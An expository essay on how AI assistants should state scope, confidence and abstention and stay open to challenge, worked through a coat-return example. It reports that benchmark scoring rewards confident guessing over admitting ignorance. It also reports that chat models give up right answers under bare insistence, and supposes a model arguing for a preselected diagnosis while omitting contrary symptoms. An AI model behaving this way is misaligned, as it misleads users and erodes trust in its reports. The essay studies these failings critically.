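In the argument that the coat's buyer can withdraw until 16 March, a program can check that 2 March plus 14 days is 16 March. It can't check that the parcel came on 2 March, which depends on the courier's records. Nor can it check that a stock coat with shortened sleeves doesn't count as made to measure, which depends on how a court would read the directive. Almost every real dispute about a coat is about points like these, so Jülich's certificates for public claims need cited records as well as a computation.

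New facts cannot invalidate a valid proof from the same axioms, but they can overturn an argument about a consumer's rights. An argument that a buyer is too late to return a coat can be flawless until the buyer mentions that the shop never told them about their right to withdraw, which can extend the deadline by a year.

Formal proofs differ from arguments in law or medicine mainly in how hard it is to argue for something false. If the axioms and the proof assistant's kernel are sound, the kernel accepts no proof of a false statement, however much the author wanted the result. A fluent writer can make a decent case for the wrong legal or medical conclusion. If a model would have argued just as well for the opposite answer, its argument is much weaker evidence than it looks, even when every sentence in it is true.

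How the model reached its answer therefore still matters for claims about the world, even to someone who only wants a good argument. The doctor in Barez and colleagues' example can check each textbook reason and still be misled, if the model picked the diagnosis first and then left out the symptoms that didn't fit. Knowing what produced the diagnosis would help, but the model's own account of that is unreliable. It may be more useful to ask for the strongest case for a different diagnosis and see whether it is any weaker.

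## Stating how far an answer holds

An answer with a good source and a sound argument can still mislead someone who applies it too widely. "You have 14 days from delivery to tell the shop" is correct for a consumer who buys a coat from a web shop in Lisbon, but the EU directive does not give that right to a Swiss buyer who orders from a Swiss shop.

An answer's scope is the places, dates and people it holds for and the assumptions it depends on. Confidence is how likely a claim is to be true. An assistant that knows only when a parcel left the warehouse might be 80% sure that the parcel arrived by 2 March. Indeterminacy means that the question has no settled answer. One example may be whether a stock coat with sleeves shortened to order counts as made to measure.

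These limits call for different remedies. The courier's records can settle the delivery date, but not the question about the sleeves. "I'm 60% sure it counts as made to measure" would be misleading, because it suggests that an answer exists and the assistant failed to find it. "A court would probably side with the buyer" is better, because it is a prediction that can turn out right or wrong.

A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" states none of these limits and doesn't warn the Swiss buyer. Because it applies equally to the 14 days and the shortened sleeves, a reader can't use it to decide which part of the answer to check, even if it helps a company in court.

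### Calibration

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions about returns. It states 90% confidence in 100 of its answers and 60% in the other 100. If about 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right, the assistant is calibrated. If only 70 of the first hundred are right, it is overconfident about them.

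Calibration alone does not make stated confidence useful. An assistant could say "75%" about each of 200 answers, get 150 right and be perfectly calibrated, but its users would not know which answers to double-check. Calibration also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

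Readers differ in what they take a word like "likely" to mean. Most people would rather be told "I don't know" than be given a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, so it matters whether a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Researchers call this abstention.

### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors.

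Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though possibly less than for an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

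Their remedy is to tell the model how much an error costs. The test sets a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only if the model is more confident than the threshold.

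With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake. With that penalty, answering would pay from 67%. The 2026 article gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The proposal is new mainly in stating the penalties in the prompt, and in using benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the test didn't state the penalty, a model would have to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution would suit every test.

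### How frontier models did

In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure. The table shows what the models did without instructions about penalties, then their average scores when a wrong answer lost them 1 point. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding could put them off by about a percentage point.

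| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer helped all four models. But when that penalty was 3 or 9 points, every model's average score was still below the zero that a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

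The study also shows that ranking models by accuracy can favor one that gives far more wrong answers. Without instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had apparently scored lower without instructions because it declined to answer more often.

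A simple fix was to ask each model twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer carried an unstated penalty of 1.

The team ran these tests in February 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since. Obscure trivia probably also makes the models look worse than everyday questions would. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely state a threshold. Someone asking about a coat doesn't mention that a mistake would cost them €200, so the assistant has to judge the stakes itself.

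A model given no explicit confidence threshold may answer even when its confidence is quite low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma 27B was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 39%. That would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost only about 0.6 points. When given an explicit threshold, the model adjusted, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. An increase of one percentage point in confidence offset an increase of only about 0.66 percentage points in the threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious.

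### Noticing that the evidence leaves a question open

Better knowledge would reduce many of these errors, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is. A model also has to recognize when the information it has fits more than one answer. If a buyer writes "I ordered a coat online, can I return it?", the answer may depend on whether the coat was from stock or made to measure. The assistant could be 95% sure that it was from stock, because most coats are, but the buyer hasn't said so.

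*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) presents a test in which one can prove whether the evidence settles a question. Each puzzle concerns a tiny invented language with eight two-valued features, so there are 256 possible languages. The prompt gives a logical rule that excludes half of them, then three dictionary entries, such as "pudo" meaning red, that narrow the rest to sixteen.

The model then gets two questions about the same evidence. In one puzzle, "helu" means fox in all 16 remaining languages, so the model should answer "fox". But eight of the languages put the subject first and the other eight put the verb first, so the model should abstain on word order. A model that always answers or always abstains gets half of these decisions right.

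Xu and Guan first tested eight setups of small open models that had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Whether these models answered had almost nothing to do with whether the evidence settled the question. Their answer rates for the two kinds of question differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B answered everything, and Qwen2.5-32B abstained on nearly everything. Someone who saw only the larger model's abstentions might have mistaken them for good judgment. (Only four of the eight setups, all from the Qwen2.5 family, followed the required answer format reliably.)

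A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, did better when it could reason first. It answered 43 percentage points more often when the evidence settled the question than when it didn't, and its answers to the settled questions were right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without reasoning, it showed no such difference in how often it answered. Even with reasoning, it got all eight related questions right in only 11 of 192 groups.

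A simple program that read only the prompts solved all 12,288 puzzles, so the prompts contained all the necessary information. But a model might understand that evidence can be ambiguous and still fail because it can't carry out the elimination. Xu and Guan reply that the decision to answer or abstain needs at most four logical operations, which makes the difficulty of the puzzles a less likely explanation, at least for the larger models. The results don't show how today's best models would do, or how often any model misses an ambiguity in ordinary questions.

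### Leaving legal questions open

One more dictionary entry can settle a question about the invented languages, but a legal question can have no settled answer even when an assistant has every relevant text. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, a 2026 proposal by Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, argues that the assistant should then leave the question open and show the competing readings.

Their example concerns three treaties on biodiversity. Researchers collect genetic material from sea life, partly in a country's own waters and partly on the high seas, guided by the traditional knowledge of an Indigenous community. They publish the genetic data, and a company later uses it to develop a product. The proposal would have an assistant respond in three ways:

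- It gives a definite answer where the treaties agree. Under the treaty on the high seas, the countries involved must send a notification before the collecting starts.
- It sets out both sides where the law is contested. The Nagoya Protocol requires sharing benefits with the community, but it doesn't reach the high seas, and the high-seas treaty doesn't settle how its own rules on sharing relate to the Protocol's.
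- It admits that it may have missed something. In a test with 15 legal questions, the best of four models found only 53% of the relevant provisions.

The case for showing both readings is strongest for people without lawyers. If an assistant gives only the reading that favors the company, the community may never learn that there was another one to argue for, while the company's lawyer would know.

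The weak part of the proposal is how it handles missing provisions. An assistant can't calculate what share it has missed without the full list. Nanda and colleagues suggest following cross-references, so that the assistant can report when an article it found mentions another that it didn't retrieve. This gives a reader a specific limit to follow up. They also suggest presenting every result as partial by default, which comes close to a general disclaimer.

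An assistant that leaves a question open should still help the user decide what to do. The buyer of the coat with the shortened sleeves still has to decide whether to post it back. An assistant can explain that the law is unsettled, give each side's argument, and add that the buyer risks paying for postage twice. The proposal is only a worked example so far, and Nanda and colleagues haven't tested whether an assistant can reliably tell settled law from contested law.

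### Jülich's constraint

Jülich's rule, which requires "Undetermined" wherever a high-stakes claim lacks a public certificate, is stricter. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People tend to treat a fluent yes or no from an AI system as settled, including on matters such as elections, health and criminal guilt.
2. A claim's being either true or false doesn't entitle anyone to assert it or deny it. They need grounds that they can produce.
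3. When a claim affects people's basic interests, other people must be able to inspect and challenge those grounds.
4. A confidence score alone is not a ground of this kind.
5. Sometimes a system can produce adequate grounds neither for yes nor for no. It must then say so and give the reason.

The second premise comes from L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that a mathematical statement is true only once somebody has a proof of it. For Brouwer, nobody may assert that the digit 7 either does or doesn't appear infinitely often in π, because nobody has proved which. Jülich adopts this restriction on what may be asserted, but not Brouwer's theory of truth. "Undetermined" describes what the system can justifiably assert, and the facts themselves may still be definite.

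Jülich illustrates the rule with an imaginary chatbot that citizens ask whether a minister took bribes for oil leases. The chatbot scores the evidence from 0 to 1 and calculates a range that must contain the exact score. Public authorities have set the threshold for an assertion at 0.7. While there are only press reports, the range is 0.42 to 0.81, which includes the threshold, so the chatbot returns "Undetermined". After a congressional committee publishes sworn testimony, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84 and the chatbot may assert the claim. If the whole range had been below 0.7, the chatbot would have returned "Denied".

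An "Undetermined" answer must come with one of four reasons. In the coat example, the records might not show when the parcel arrived. The buyer might be a business, which would put the question outside the system's scope. The system's calculation might not establish which side of the threshold the case falls on. Or the system might have run out of time for the search. Including the reason makes the answer more useful than "I don't know", because a buyer who learns that the delivery date is missing knows to contact the courier.

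### What a yes-or-no system commits itself to

Jülich uses a short lemma to address whether a better system could do without "Undetermined". Suppose a system has a declared scope, such as all questions about returning goods under EU law. Suppose also that it always says yes or no, and always attaches a certificate that passes the check only if the answer is correct. Then every question in the scope can be decided by asking the system, checking the certificate and reading off the answer.

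The proof is little longer than that sentence, and Jülich calls it intentionally elementary. Its contrapositive is useful: if no available method decides every question in the scope, a system that always answers yes or no must sometimes answer without a valid certificate. Its operator can narrow the scope, provide more computing time, accept weaker certificates or allow a reply other than yes or no.

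A yes-or-no system is therefore fine for counting days, but not once the scope includes shortened sleeves. The lemma doesn't show which scopes contain questions that no method can decide, or that every answer needs a certificate. That depends on the premises above.

### Who sets the standard, and how much goes unanswered?

Jülich accepts that legal, democratic or professional bodies have to choose the threshold, because mathematics can't supply it, and that agreement may be extremely hard to reach in a polarized society. The advantage is that the threshold becomes a public number that people can argue about, rather than an unplanned result of training.

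But the result depends heavily on the threshold. With the committee's report, the minister's range was 0.76 to 0.84. A threshold of 0.7 gives "Asserted" and a threshold of 0.8 gives "Undetermined". At 0.85, the whole range falls below the threshold and the rule gives "Denied", although the evidence of bribery has not changed. Strictly, "Denied" would mean only that the evidence falls short of the standard for asserting the claim, but most citizens would surely read it as a finding that the minister is innocent. A second, much lower threshold for denials would fix this.

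Jülich reports no experiment, so it is unknown how many questions would go unanswered, but probably many would. Methods that calculate guaranteed ranges for large neural networks tend to produce very wide ones, and a wide range usually includes the threshold. Jülich thinks restraint is often better than unwarranted confidence in these domains, but also expects frustrated users to switch to chatbots without such rules. People about whom there are few good records could get "Undetermined" more often and so face more delays. A company could also manipulate the rate of unanswered questions, for example by cutting the time allowed for finding a certificate whenever it would rather not answer. Jülich therefore wants outside auditors to be able to check these settings.

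The most serious objection is to the fourth premise. If a system's probabilities are calibrated, it could just report them. A patient deciding whether to go to the hospital needs to know whether the chance of a heart attack is 2% or 40%, and an answer of "Undetermined" leaves that out.

Jülich replies that such numbers describe a class of cases. Suppose a calibrated system assigns a 90% probability to each of 1,000 accusations of bribery. About 100 of the accused would be innocent, but the number gives them nothing to dispute. A list of payments would give them something to dispute, because an innocent person could show that the money came from somewhere else.

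Both points seem right, and they are compatible. The constraint restricts flat assertions and denials, and Jülich allows an "Undetermined" to come with descriptive information and references to the record. A medical assistant could therefore report a 40% risk, explain what it is based on and decline to give a diagnosis. A calibrated probability may well be enough for somebody's own decision, but it isn't enough for a verdict on another person.

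### Dropping uncertain claims

Between answering in full and abstaining, a system can keep some claims and drop the rest. Conformal methods do this in a way that meets an error rate chosen in advance. With a target of 10%, one version works like this:

1. A model answers 99 questions typical of those that users ask. A program splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, and people mark the claims true or false.
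2. For each answer, the program records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. Dropping every claim up to that score would have left only true ones.
3. The program sorts the 99 recorded scores from low to high and takes the 90th, say 0.82.
4. When a user asks a new question, the program drops every claim that scores 0.82 or less.

If the new question is of the same kind as the 99, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th score is therefore at least 90%, and in that case every remaining claim is true. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but if they are poor, the program has to drop more claims.

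The guarantee is an average over questions. If 80% of users ask about ordinary coats and get error-free answers 95% of the time, the target still holds even if the other 20%, who ask about tailored coats, get them only 70% of the time. The guarantee fails if users start asking different questions or the law changes after people have marked the claims. A claim counts as true if the people who marked it accepted it as true, which is little help on a question without a settled answer. Jülich accepts conformal guarantees as a possible part of a certificate if the certificate states which class of cases they cover.

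The guarantee also doesn't cover what the program leaves out. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, and a partial answer can be worse than an empty one. Suppose "You have 14 days from delivery to tell the shop" scores 0.97, and "You can't withdraw if the shop made the coat to your measurements" scores 0.78. The program keeps the rule and drops the exception that limits it. A buyer with a tailored coat then sends it back and gets no refund. To avoid this, the program would have to keep or drop a rule and its exceptions together, as one claim.

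## What makes an answer open to challenge

A buyer can see an answer's sources, reasons and limits and still think that the answer is wrong. The answer is open to challenge if it meets four conditions:

1. The buyer can see the grounds for the answer.
2. The buyer can dispute each ground separately.
3. A person or program has to respond to the objection.
4. A good objection changes the outcome.

A shop that refuses a return because of "a risk score of 83, based on your order history" fails the second condition, since no buyer can work out what any one order contributed to the 83. A complaint form that nobody reads fails the third. (The law sometimes supplies the third condition, as when EU data protection rules let people contest certain automated decisions.)

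*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list for automated decisions, including explanations, interaction between the system and the challenger, and redress, which means fixing whatever a successful objection exposes. The challenger also has to give grounds for the objection. In the paper's example, a program refuses a loan because the applicant has taken career breaks. The applicant could object without knowing the reason, but an applicant who knows it can show that an employer encouraged the breaks for training.

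### Explanation and compliance

An answer can come with a full explanation and still be impossible to change. Leofante and colleagues point out that the usual requirements for explainable systems don't include correcting the faults an explanation reveals.

The explanation may also be too weak to support an objection. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined common tools for explaining automated decisions. One of them, LIME, estimates whether each fact about a person raised or lowered the result. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved a refused applicant's chances, which looks like a mistake. They prove that, even if it is one, it shows only that the program's estimates are inaccurate for some applicant with similar details. Most such programs make errors somewhere, and this refusal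 could still be correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. They have loans and exams in mind, but the first two carry over easily to the coat:

- A fact about the person is wrong, and the correct fact would change the decision. For example, the assistant has the wrong delivery date.
- The system left out evidence that would overrule its decision, such as an email in which the shop agreed to take the coat back.
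- Equally good systems disagree about the case. Suppose 30 out of 100 such programs would approve a loan and 70 would refuse it. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of them are wrong, so a program picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

Disagreement between systems is weaker evidence against a refusal than a wrong date is. It shows that the refusal depended partly on which system happened to be used, but not that it was a mistake.

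The opposite problem is an assistant that complies too easily. One that grants a refund to everyone who complains meets the fourth condition, because good objections change its answer. But bad objections change it too, so buyers can't tell from its agreement whether they were right. One test is to raise a good objection and a bad one with equal insistence. Only the good one should change the answer, though chat models can give way to insistence alone.

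### What a challenge can target

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts that people can dispute in different ways. Suppose an assistant tells a buyer: "Your coat arrived on 2 March and you posted it back on 20 March. Buyers have 14 days from delivery, so you are almost certainly too late, unless the shop never told you about your right to withdraw." The table shows five of Toulmin's parts.

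| Part | In this answer | A challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (the conclusion) | You are too late. | "The shop's own terms give me 30 days." |
| Data (the facts of the case) | The coat arrived on 2 March and you posted it back on 20 March. | "The courier's record shows that it arrived on 9 March." |
| Warrant (the rule that links the data to the claim) | Buyers have 14 days from delivery. | "The 14 days are for telling the shop, and I did that on 10 March." |
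| Qualifier (how sure the claim is) | Almost certainly | "How can you be almost certain without having seen the shop's terms?" |
| Rebuttal (the exceptions) | Unless the shop never told you about your right | "That exception applies to me, because the shop never mentioned the right." |

Challenging the warrant exposes a mistake. Under Article 14 of the directive, a buyer who told the shop on 10 March has until 24 March to send the coat back, so this buyer was in time. Both dates in the assistant's answer could be correct, and someone who checked only the dates would miss the mistake.

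Answering a dispute about the data requires records, while answering one about the warrant requires reading the law. A challenge to the qualifier might make the conclusion less certain without overturning it.

### Arguments with scores

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system that lets users dispute parts of an argument separately. It decides whether a claim is true in three steps:

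1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It can then write arguments for and against each of those.
2. The model gives each argument a starting score from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. The claim also gets a starting score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
3. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD combines the scores. If the claim's final score is above 0.5, the system labels it true.

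DF-QuAD first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporting arguments have strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, their combined strength is:

$$s = 1-(1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_n)$$

The attacking arguments get a combined strength *a* in the same way, and a side with no arguments gets 0. If the claim's starting score is *b*, its final score is:

$$\begin{cases} b+(1-b)(s-a) & \text{if } s \ge a \\ b-b(a-s) & \text{if } a > s \end{cases}$$

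The claim "The buyer can still return the coat" starts with a score of 0.5. The supporting argument, "The buyer told the shop within 14 days of delivery", scores 0.8. The attacking argument, "The shop shortened the sleeves to order, so the coat was made to measure", scores 0.3. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75, so the system labels the claim true.

The shop now objects that the coat arrived earlier than the buyer said, and someone lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.2. The final score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.45, which reverses the verdict.

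The shop could counter the supporting argument with another, "The courier's record gives an earlier date," instead of changing the score by hand. If the new argument scores 0.75, the same rule lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. This is the better way to object because it gives a reason that the buyer can dispute.

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has two properties that they associate with contestability. First, raising the starting score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's final score, and raising the starting score of an argument against the claim never increases it. Second, adding an argument for the claim never lowers the final score, and adding one against the claim never increases it. An argument that attacks an argument against the claim counts as an argument for the claim.

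Even a useless rule that gave every claim a final score of 0.5 would have both properties, because "never lowers" includes no change at all. Freedman and colleagues mention a different rule that satisfies stricter versions of the properties. The properties also hold for unjustified edits. A shop with no courier's record could lower the supporting argument's score to 0.2 and get the same 0.45. The rule makes the effect of an objection predictable, but someone still has to judge whether the objection is good.

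### Accuracy against ordinary prompting

Freedman and colleagues compared their system with three ordinary prompts, which asked a model to say whether a claim is true, to state its confidence in the claim, or to reason before answering. Each test used 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for two OpenAI models from 2024, with the system using one argument for and one against each claim.

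| Model and type of claim | Direct question | Confidence | Reasoning first | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model scores claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several-step questions | 77% | 74% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 71% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

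Freedman and colleagues conclude that their system performs about as well as ordinary prompting. That is fair only when the model also scores the claim itself. When the claim starts with a score of 0.5 and only the arguments can change it, accuracy is 5 to 12 points below the best ordinary prompting method.

The last column is also within two points of the "Confidence" column in every row. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the starting score the model gives the claim. A user can change this score, for example from 0.9 to 0.5, but the system gives no grounds for the original score.

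A later system from the same research group did better without scoring the claim. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) had models write general arguments about treatments for a brain tumor, based on clinical guidelines. A program then kept only the arguments that applied to each patient. On 360 invented patients, the best version using the open model Qwen3-30B matched the expected advice 88.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% when the same model judged each treatment directly. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, the best version scored 84.9%, compared with 87.8% for direct judgments. Picking the best of eight versions for each model after the test overstates the method's accuracy, since the worst version matched only 44% of the time.

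Dejl and colleagues also tried correcting a version of the program that had matched 80% of the expected advice. For one elderly patient, it wrongly favored a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery on a tumor deep in the brain. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy, and they clarified two descriptions so that the program would recognize when surgery was unsuitable. Because all patients shared the same general arguments, the match rose to 88% across the whole set, but a bad correction would affect other patients just as easily.

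### Who writes the arguments?

The language model still writes the arguments and sets their scores. Freedman and colleagues call the result a faithful explanation because a fixed rule derives the verdict from the arguments and scores, but this makes only the last step faithful. Why the model scored an argument 0.8 remains hidden, and the model may have left out the best argument.

The choice of scoring method can also matter a great deal. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model for a score with three more elaborate methods, which have the model write several versions of an argument and measure how much the versions vary. In one test with the small model Gemma 2, asking for a score gave 66% correct verdicts and the other methods gave 46% to 53%, where guessing would give about 50%. Asking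 was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 setups and never significantly worse than the best, which partly supports Freedman and colleagues' choice. But Zhou and colleagues ran each setup only once, on fairly small models.

A visible score is still better than a hidden one, because a user can change it and see what happens, but nobody can show what the right score is. In the coat example, lowering the supporting argument from 0.8 to 0.35 leaves the claim true, at 0.525, while lowering it to 0.25 makes it false. A buyer and a shop could argue over those two numbers without ever reaching agreement. Freedman and colleagues expect people to disagree widely about how strong an argument is.

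Scores also handle legal exceptions poorly. Suppose everyone agrees that the shop made the coat to the buyer's measurements, so the attacking argument scores 1. If the claim starts at 0.9 and the supporting argument scores 0.8, the final score is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72. The system's answer would still be that the buyer can return the coat, although Article 16 excludes the right to withdraw in this case, no matter how promptly the buyer acted.

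### Leaving the verdict to a logic engine

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using a logic engine instead of numerical scores. The engine works with facts, assumptions and rules, some of which hold only "normally". An argument can attack another argument's conclusion, one of its premises, or its use of a rule. These three targets correspond roughly to Toulmin's claim, data and warrant. The engine then labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided.

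For the coat, one rule might be "If the buyer told the shop within 14 days, the buyer can normally withdraw." A second might be "If the shop made the coat to measure, the first rule doesn't apply." Once the engine accepts that the coat was made to measure, the argument from the first rule fails, however early the buyer told the shop.

ABDA-NL comes with a model of *Popov v. Hayashi*, a real lawsuit between two men who claimed the same baseball. Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, and under one rule, a person who testifies to having full control normally had it. Another rule blocks that inference because the testimony was inconsistent. A user who disagrees can switch off the assumption that inconsistent testimony is unreliable. Before applying the change, the program lists the conclusions the change would affect. The user can also open any conclusion as a debate, with each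 challenge followed by the replies to it.

The language model mainly translates. When a user types a new rule in plain English, the model turns it into logical notation, a program checks the notation's form, and the user sees the exact result before accepting it. The model also answers questions about the case, and the program checks any quotations in those answers against the documents. The answers don't affect which conclusions the engine accepts, and the engine works without the model.

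This deals with the objection about scores, but people still have to choose the rules. Bowers and colleagues adapted the 38 rules for *Popov v. Hayashi* from a scholar's published analysis. The engine can derive what follows from a rule about made-to-measure coats, but it can't check whether the rule matches the directive.

ABDA-NL also can't make anybody accept an objection. Someone who receives a link to another user's case can inspect it but has to save a private copy to make changes. A buyer could switch off "The shop made this coat to measure" and win the argument in that copy, but that wouldn't change the shop's decision. Bowers and colleagues present a demonstration without a user study, so it is unclear how well people without training in logic would find the weak point in an argument.

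### Contestability and falsifiability

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt compares contestability in law with falsifiability in science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. For example, the theory that water always boils at 100°C is falsifiable, because seeing water boil at a lower temperature, as it does on a mountain, contradicts it.

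In a keynote summarized in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Legal Contestability and Scientific Falsifiability in AI Decision-Making* (2025), Hildebrandt argued that legal decisions are legitimate only if people can contest them through institutions that check one another. Hildebrandt also warned that interest in explainable AI distracts lawyers from justification: "Explaining how a system works is not the same as justifying its effects." For example, a shop could accurately explain that its program refuses every order containing the word "alteration", but that would not justify refusing an order for a stock coat with shortened sleeves.

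Hildebrandt has also written a chapter on language models, whose abstract appears in The Living Library. The chapter argues that courts should look beyond how a model generates its output, and that researchers should state a theory of what the model is meant to capture and then test whether real-world patterns contradict that theory.

A related proposal by Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, would require companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning to explore other ways of modeling the same person. Hildebrandt adds that the "ground truth" developers use to score a system is often disputable, as when doctors disagree about a diagnosis. In the brain tumor study, for example, the expected advice came from rules that one oncologist had helped to write and review, so the 88% match measures agreement with those rules rather than patient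 outcomes.

The comparison with science is another argument against vague hedges. A buyer can't contest "You may be able to return it, depending on the circumstances" because it is compatible with almost any outcome.

However, testing a model is different from contesting its answer. A good test record doesn't settle a dispute about one coat, and a buyer can win that dispute without refuting anything about the model. A legal dispute also has to end so that the buyer and the shop know who keeps the money, while a theory stays open to refutation indefinitely.

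## How models respond when challenged

When someone challenges an answer, the model should revise it as much as the evidence in the challenge warrants. "That's wrong" provides a little evidence of an error, because people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. For a legal question, a quotation from the relevant law is usually much stronger evidence.

### How far an answer should move

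Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{challenge if the answer is right})}{P(\text{challenge if the answer is wrong})}$$

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a buyer is too late to return a coat, which is odds of 9 to 1. The buyer says "That's wrong", which buyers are twice as likely to say when the assistant is wrong as when it is right. The odds fall to 9 to 2, or about 82%, so the assistant should keep its answer but be slightly less sure of it. If the buyer instead quotes a statute that people would be twenty times as likely to quote if the assistant were wrong, the odds fall to 9 to 20, or about 31%, and the assistant should drop its answer.

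Repeating an objection shouldn't add much evidence against an answer, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. If the assistant treated five repeats of "That's wrong" as five separate pieces of evidence, its confidence in the answer would fall to 22%.

In real conversations nobody knows these probabilities exactly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore uses Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a change of answer, not as a description of how models work. It also judges a change by the evidence available at the time. A model may have updated correctly if it followed a credible source to a wrong answer. Giving in to a bare assertion is a bad update even if the assertion is true, and giving in because the user wants agreement, rather than because of evidence, is sycophancy.

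### Right answers dropped and wrong answers fixed

The share of answers a model changes when challenged doesn't show whether it became more accurate, so a test has to separate four outcomes: the model keeps a right answer, drops a right answer, keeps a wrong answer or fixes a wrong answer. Suppose two assistants each get 80 of 100 questions right and each change 20 answers when challenged. One fixes its 20 wrong answers and ends with 100 right, while the other drops 20 right answers and ends with 60.

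Early experiments mainly measured how often answers changed and how far accuracy fell. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?" after they answered. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reversed about 46% of their answers and that accuracy fell by 17% on average.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 math and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two separate conversations, once with "Are you sure?" and once with "You are wrong!" They counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

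| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right dropped | "Are you sure?": wrong fixed | "You are wrong!": right dropped | "You are wrong!": wrong fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

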